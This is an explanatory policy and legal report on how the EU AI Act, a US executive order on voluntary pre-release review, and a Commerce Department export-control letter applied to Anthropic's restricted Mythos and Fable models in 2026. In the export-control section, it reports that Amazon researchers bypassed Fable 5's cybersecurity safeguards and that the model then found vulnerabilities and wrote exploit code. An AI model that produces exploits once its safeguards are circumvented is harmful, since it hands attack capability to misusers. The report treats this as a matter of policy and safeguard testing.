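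Techzine reported that ENISA may use the model only for defence. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute, like ENISA, did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. On 6 October Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members to a new access tier that includes Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic counts ENISA as an ordinary member, the agency should have received it then.

The Commission's enforcement powers began less than six weeks before the September announcement and may have helped bring it about, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they began. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" and did not say whether political pressure had been decisive.

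### Whether the AI Act reached Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the Commission could only ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, because the AI Office could not enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models until 2 August. This would have been true even if Anthropic had been selling the model in every member state. From 2 August the Commission can demand access to a model and fine a provider that fails to make it available for evaluation. Sioli and Regnier both pointed to August when asked what they could do about Anthropic.

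It was less clear whether the Act would cover Mythos even then. Article 2 covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a model available there, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Coverage therefore depended on whether Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to anyone in the EU, even though the company was based in California and offered free credits.

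The AI Act apparently did not apply to Claude Mythos in April and May. Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on drafting the Act, told POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined for this reason, and that Anthropic would face binding obligations if it released the model on the market. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, agreed in CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* that a closed preview might keep Mythos outside the Act.

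There were also arguments for the opposite view. Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". CMS found it unclear whether the Act applies when a model that is blocked in Europe is used to hack computers there. The wording seems to count against the Commission. It refers to AI systems, the products that companies build around models, whereas the duties to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks fall on providers of general-purpose models. An attack in Europe might bring the attacker's system under the Act without making Anthropic responsible for the model it uses.

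A better argument starts from Anthropic's own use of the model. According to The Decoder, EU guidelines treat even internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or if it affects people's rights there. If Anthropic relied on Mythos Preview to build or secure the Claude service it sells to Europeans, the Act might have applied, but the Commission would have needed facts about Anthropic's internal work that it could not yet demand.

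According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Jimmy Farrell of the policy group Pour Demain argued that the AI Office has a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic plans to deploy it in the EU, because the Act covers systemic risk throughout a model's life, including pre-training, the first and largest-scale phase of its training. Anthropic said it would not sell Mythos Preview generally but wanted to sell other models of that class, so his argument fits the successors better than the model in dispute.

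Anthropic could have answered that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. CMS thought this defence would probably be available. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS did not think Glasswing was likely to count as that. This seems generous to Anthropic, because its partners were running the model on widely used software and the company had already published a price list.

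Regnier tried to avoid the market question. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes him on 17 April as saying that signatories of the Code must assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". This makes sense as a statement about risk, since a model can endanger European networks without being on sale in Europe. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover, and signatories ordinarily have to give the AI Office documents rather than access to the model. This fits what the Commission had obtained by late May, which was what Regnier called "extensive information" from Anthropic but no access to the model.

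The Commission did not publicly commit to one view that spring. In April Regnier said it was examining the implications under EU law, and Dombrovskis said much the same on 4 May. The Commission could have designated Mythos as a model with systemic risk, apparently without evaluating it first. CMS doubted that this would achieve much, and the AI Office had not done it by 12 May.

Anthropic's expansion made it much easier to determine whether the Act covered Mythos Preview. Once organisations in seven member states could use the model, Anthropic would be supplying it in the EU, and at those prices the supply would be hard to call non-commercial. Mythos 5 is probably covered too, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June. The Act's scope was therefore in serious doubt for about eight weeks, during which the Commission could not have enforced it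 anyway. The doubt would matter far more if a developer now kept a new model out of Europe entirely.

### The case for a narrow release, and the European objection

Each additional user of a restricted model adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. By June, Glasswing's partners were also finding flaws faster than people could check and patch them. Harry Law, the Cambridge researcher, thought Anthropic might be trying to limit access to the best outside testers while minimising the risk of leaks and "bureaucratic drag". Europeans also benefit from repairs that others make. When the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw that Mythos found, a hospital in Lisbon that runs Linux can install the fix without using the model.

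This doesn't help with software that a company has written for itself. No American partner will search a Spanish bank's in-house payment system for flaws. Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven and former Commission official, told Schaefer that European banks were among the most alarmed, because finance is so interconnected and still depends on ageing software. The biggest American banks already had access. The European complaint is therefore stronger where an organisation's defences depend on code that nobody else will examine than where it uses shared software.

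Some critics objected to who was deciding on access. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, worried that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks, which would be as much a problem for Americans as for Europeans. Anthropic partly agreed, suggesting in its launch announcement that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors might eventually be best placed to take on this work.

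The security argument justifies a short list of partners but does not explain why the first list was entirely American. Anthropic had let the British institute test the model, and by mid-April it was reportedly ready to offer Mythos to British banks, so it evidently did not consider every foreign user too risky. Ilves attributes Europe's exclusion to its regulation, its lack of expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. Regulation has the least support of these explanations. Anthropic had signed the Code, and it invited organisations from seven member states two months before the AI Office could enforce the law, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to stay outside the law.

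The point about expertise is harder for the EU to dismiss. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, but it had struggled the previous autumn to fill senior posts and compete with private salaries, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic invited ENISA, a Commission official told POLITICO that the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model. ENISA might well have had to wait even if Anthropic had said yes in April.

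## The US system of voluntary review before release

In the spring of 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more organisations, but it had no settled procedure for deciding who gets a new model first. On 2 June President Trump told officials to design one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers volunteer to show the government their most capable models before release and work with it to choose the first users.

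### The draft that Trump would not sign

By 5 May the White House was considering an executive order on frontier models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which attributed the change of mood in Washington to Mythos and similar models. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans. An early draft of the order would have made review before release mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

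According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and invited leading AI executives. It then abruptly postponed the event. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, attributes the postponement to concern that the order could hinder American competitiveness. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (from the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that day that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

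Politico published a leaked draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text Trump signed twelve days after the cancelled ceremony was nearly identical to the draft. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable changes, but neither concerned whether the review was voluntary, so the mandatory version had apparently been dropped before the planned ceremony.

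One change cut the government's early access from a maximum of 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14. A 90-day review could use up a developer's whole lead over its competitors. For example, OpenAI reported coming close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark only 80 days after Anthropic announced it.

The other change added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of people to consult. The order does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, so CAISI had no guaranteed role in the new system. It was the government's most experienced public tester and had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. About a week later, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a White House directive had curbed the centre's work.

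### How a model becomes a "covered frontier model"

Section 3 of the order puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.

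On a strict reading, the order has the NSA director set the threshold but leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Developers can "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model qualifies. Breaking Defense (2026) interpreted the order as giving the NSA the central role in both setting and applying the threshold.

The NSA's tests for this threshold measure what a model can do, while the thresholds in the AI Act and Biden's 2023 order count the computing operations used in training. Capabilities are closer to the actual danger, but a developer cannot work out the test results beforehand, whereas it can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

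The tests cover only cyber capabilities. Biden's order also covered biological weapons, and the EU's Code of Practice adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the definition in Trump's order.

### What the order asks of developers

A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
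2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply.
3. It works with the government to select the trusted partners who will have early access.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as the time before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

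The order does not define trusted partners, but it gives two purposes for their early access: promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help defenders get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The defenders it lists are all domestic: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

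Section 3 of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order sets no penalty for developers that decline the review, and it gives officials no power to stop a release if a model does badly in it. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers, whereas Trump's order cites only his general authority under the Constitution and federal law.

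The ban on licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export controls, which the government used against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of the order if a review took 50 days or officials pressed it to drop a partner.

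### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The first test of the system came in late June, before the benchmark and the framework were due on 1 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners. The administration was still building its framework when they made the request, Axios reported on 25 June, citing one source. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the plan for a limited release in a memo.

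OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June. It said it had told the government which partners were taking part, whereas Axios reported that the government would approve them. If officials had to approve the partners, they could veto OpenAI's choice of customers rather than just being informed of it.

The request did not follow the procedure in the order, under which the developer approaches the government and the two offices that contacted OpenAI have only a consulting role. The NSA was also not yet required to have set its threshold. Fortune reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, had not reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. The White House did not publish a standard that would explain why it wanted the model restricted.

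OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, but complied. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the partners had used it for 13 days. The government had worked closely with the company before the wider release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Early access was already becoming normal practice by the time the framework was due.

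### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that officials had finished the framework by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Staff presented it to companies on 4 August. The same day, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official responded that unclassified material does not have to be shared with everyone.

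What is known of its contents comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who described these terms to Axios:

- The framework covers closed models if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments. Employees have limited access to them, and detailed logs record who uses them.
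- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The term "national security risks" could extend beyond the cyber capabilities in the order. Without a definition, a company whose model raised biological risks would not know whether it was covered.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. They learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but if they find a serious problem, it will be just before launch, when a delay costs the company most.

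Excluding open models leaves a large gap. Review before release matters most for them because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Some of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But it could have applied to American open models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they might add open models later.

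### Who joined, and whether foreign governments can

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the 4 August meeting, according to Forlini, and the Daily Signal adds Google. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies there had agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements, and no official list of participants was available. Attendance is good evidence that a company is interested, but weaker evidence that it has promised to submit its next model.

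Reports differ on how much AI companies had seen of the framework before the meeting. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

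The order does not say whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, and after the August meeting Axios could not establish whether any would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, which shows that a European agency could get a new American model once the framework was complete, but not that the agency had any status under the framework.

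This uncertainty was a practical problem for the Commission. A European agency negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI for access could not know whether the company was free to grant it, whether US officials would want to approve the agency, or which officials to ask.

### The dispute over secrecy

People who otherwise disagree about regulating AI criticised the decision not to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw none for hiding how the programme works. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations had written to the White House asking it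 to publish the framework.

The administration's defenders justified the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document was still changing. National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would help attackers. But it does not explain why the public cannot know which companies take part, how a firm becomes a trusted partner, or who can extend a review.

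Protect Democracy, an American legal advocacy group, filed a request on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. On 1 September it sued four government bodies, including the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In its complaint, the group alleged that new models were already going through the secret review. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

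### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

The main argument for voluntary review is speed. The administration finished its framework 60 days after signing the order. Biden's officials had not finished their reporting rule after nearly fifteen months, and the EU could not enforce its duties for model providers in the first year those duties applied. Officials can also revise a framework as models change, without going back to Congress. The White House again relied on voluntary commitments in its September accord with six AI companies, whose representatives met officials on 3 December to set dates for audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

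Moving quickly left officials less time to define terms. Two people familiar with the August meeting told the Daily Signal that some in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, though others said this was because it was still evolving. A company deciding whether to submit a model needs to know whether the model is covered, and Biden's unfinished reporting rule at least included a numerical threshold.

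Critics argue that a company cannot freely refuse a government that has so many other ways to hurt it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the procedures it creates, including the classified tests and the review period. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, which is the sort of advice lawyers give about requirements they expect their clients to meet.

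Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could let it punish companies in conflict with the administration. He could point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The label barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic had sued.

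The evidence supports the critics' claims about pressure more than their claims about the outcome. The order against Anthropic was less than two weeks old, so OpenAI had strong reason to expect serious consequences if it refused. But the restriction was short, and the public got access to the model. This is also a single case in which the company complied, so it can't establish what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a case in which a developer refused and faced no consequences.

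A statute could make the review compulsory and the delay longer, but it could also add a published definition of the models covered, a deadline that binds officials as well as companies, and a way to challenge a decision. The AI Act has some of these protections. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission has to decide. Congress could write similar protections into law and still keep the NSA's tests classified.

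OpenAI asked for a binding law on the day that Trump signed the order. Its paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed the proposal to both real safety concerns and self-interest, since large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than small ones. Still, the proposal is consistent with OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 three weeks later. The company was willing to accept compulsory review under known rules, but two White House offices made a request that was not based on any published standard.

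## The US export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review but left the government's existing powers in place. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. The US government had used export controls on AI before, but almost entirely to restrict sales of advanced chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first time the government had enforced export controls to control access to a model.

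### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

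Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June. It called the episode a misunderstanding and said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

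Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

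The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, it might be able to respond to another such order by cutting off only some of its users.

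### How the government lifted the controls

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. Over 80 cybersecurity professionals, including senior figures at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. European officials and other American allies complained about depending on Washington's decisions.

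On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He had decided the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to Semafor, an annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply these organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use the model. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

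Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, describes the commitments Anthropic made in return, as recorded in the 30 June letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

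Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. It began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Under their proposal, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it.

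The government arguably got more from the negotiations than it had demanded. The June order covered two named models, whereas the commitments extend to future ones. Anthropic also continued to consult officials about which foreign Glasswing partners should get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

### What an is-informed letter does

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, by which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. The Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concerned particular customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, whereas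 the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement. According to S&P Global (2026), he also testified that no interagency review took place before the letter to Anthropic.

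Formally, the letter required a licence for exports rather than banning them, and Anthropic could apply for one through the BIS website. This procedure suits a shipment of machines to a known buyer much better than an online service that, according to Anthropic, reached hundreds of millions of people. A company can't realistically seek approval for each customer who opens an account.

### The two legal grounds

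Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions on which Lutnick relied.

The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to HEAL Security, the department had never before used this provision against an AI model on general sale.

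The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the 2018 act. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a foreign military intelligence service in certain countries, or support its work. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. EU countries are not covered.

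Neither provision settles whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an export, so lawyers look at the definitions in the EAR.

### Export, release and deemed export

Under section 734.13, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. "Foreign person" is a narrower term than "foreign national" because the deemed-export rules do not apply to permanent residents of the United States, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains.

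A deemed export requires a release, meaning that the foreign person must actually learn something about the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one either, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A visitor who walks past a machine in a factory has not learned how to build it. Similarly, a Fable customer sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code.

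The regulations make a similar distinction for ordinary software. BIS treats the transfer of source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a possible deemed export, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs.

### BIS's earlier view of remote access

In three advisory opinions, BIS had considered services that run on a remote server. BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider did not send the customer any software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Sending customers controlled software to install, however, would be an export.

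Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) describes the 2011 opinion, which concerned foreign administrators who maintain a cloud provider's systems. BIS applied its 2009 reasoning that the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, and did not require deemed-export licences for these employees.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the facts of the Fable case. A foreign customer sent data to a program on an American server and got the processed data back, without downloading the program. BIS decided that there was no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". DeButts (2014), a lawyer, thought the three opinions together showed how companies could sell online software abroad without an export licence. The opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and the industry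 had widely relied on them.

The EAR also has an exception, in section 734.7, for published software, which covers software that has been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. The argument is awkward because Anthropic sold access to Fable without distributing the program. If online use does not transfer the software, there is no export and Anthropic doesn't need the exception. If online use does transfer it, Anthropic had been distributing Fable to the general public for three days before the order, which makes the exception look more promising. The exception would be harder to apply to Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use.

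The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this power. That seems right about the House's view, but the bill is weaker evidence of what the 2018 act means, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to show that an AI model is an item subject to the EAR.

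### How the rules apply to four people

The letter and the older opinions lead to different results for most of Anthropic's foreign customers. The table assumes that everyone except the engineer in Lyon is in the United States.

| Person | Under the letter of 12 June | Under BIS's earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who sends prompts from Lyon | Licence needed for an export to France | No licence needed, because the engineer uses a service |
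| French citizen on a work visa who sends prompts from Boston | Licence needed for a deemed export to France | No licence needed, because prompting releases no technology |
| French citizen with US permanent residence who sends prompts | No licence needed, because this is not a "foreign person" | No licence needed |
| French employee on a work visa who handles Anthropic's weights | Licence needed for a deemed export to France | Probably a deemed export, but BIS enforced no licence requirement for it |

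The letter covered destinations as well as people, so an American who sent a prompt while visiting Lyon would apparently have needed the same licence as a French engineer there. Anthropic would have had to check both its customers' status and their location, whereas under BIS's 2009 opinion it did not have to ask about nationality.

The older opinions leave one exception in the case of the engineer in Lyon. The model's answer might itself contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted item. The 2014 opinion's remark about technology seems to allow for this, but it would justify controls only on such answers, not on every use of the model.

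Whether Commerce could apply a deemed-export control to the employee in Boston depends on the meaning of "release". If prompting Fable transfers the model's technology, then using it from a laptop in Boston counts as an export to France, even though the server is also in the United States. If prompting doesn't transfer the technology, Commerce had no basis for the control.

Anthropic's statement said the order applied to "any foreign national", but Lutnick wrote "foreign person". The first term would cover a French citizen with permanent US residence, but the second would not, at least while she was in the United States. The difference did not affect such a person's access in June, because the shutdown also cut off American citizens.

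The rules are a much better fit for an employee who handles the weights. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both treat weights as technology that a company can release. But BIS had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before it took effect, so it was not enforcing any licence requirement for weights when the letter to Anthropic imposed one. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June removed this obstacle for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, even though the two share an underlying model.

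### The security case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not give his reasons in the June letter, so the government's case has to be drawn from other official statements. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of the model spreading. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

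Officials may also have been worried about China. Semafor reported that they had objected to Anthropic supplying Mythos to partners with close Chinese links, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A China-linked group had also reportedly gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, cautions that this account came from a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government never raised the matter.

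The security case for the order rests on what someone could do with Fable 5 if its safeguards failed, rather than on the particular flaws that Amazon found. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would have the same capability. The Amazon report showed that the safeguards could fail. Officials could not be sure that the next failure would be as minor, and withdrawing the model after a serious attack would not undo the harm.

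Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique had not unlocked any of these special abilities. It tested the same tasks on less capable models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company said it had set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique had only unblocked requests within that margin. No one had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that developers probably can't prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a standard requiring them to would halt new releases across the industry.

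Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim. The cybersecurity experts' open letter also supported its view that officials had overstated the threat. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's suggestion that CAISI's assessments had supported the order, unless CAISI had reached a different view in early June.

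On the evidence available, Anthropic has the better argument about Amazon's report. It has a weaker answer to the concern that someone might find a worse jailbreak later, because tests of one technique can't rule out another. But this concern applies to any powerful model that depends on safeguards, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

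Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government could have been using. The narrower one restricts a model only if the model lets an adversary do something new, while the broader one restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence works only under the narrower standard. Hoefer points out that the broader standard is easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. Lutnick did not say which standard he was applying.

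The way the government lifted the controls suggests that officials cared at least as much about who was using the models as about the jailbreak. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government let it return first. This makes sense if the aim was to limit the capability to approved organisations.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court over its "supply chain risk" label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. His reaction is evidence that he was hostile to Anthropic, but not that Lutnick acted out of hostility. The settlement within three weeks fits a dispute over security and control better than a plan to destroy the company.

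### The legal objections

The main objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. BIS's own opinions support this, and a Fable customer learns even less about the software than someone who downloads a program in object code. The government's best answer is that repeated access might transfer some of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own system on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. BIS also wrote in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations, and it was not thinking of AI models when it considered rented computing capacity.

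Harvard Law Review doubts that the possibility of distillation is enough to treat use of a model as a transfer of it. Programmers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a massive number of questions, so it is a poor reason to treat one question from an engineer in Lyon as a transfer. Distillation would better support limits on unusually heavy use or on accounts linked to rival laboratories.

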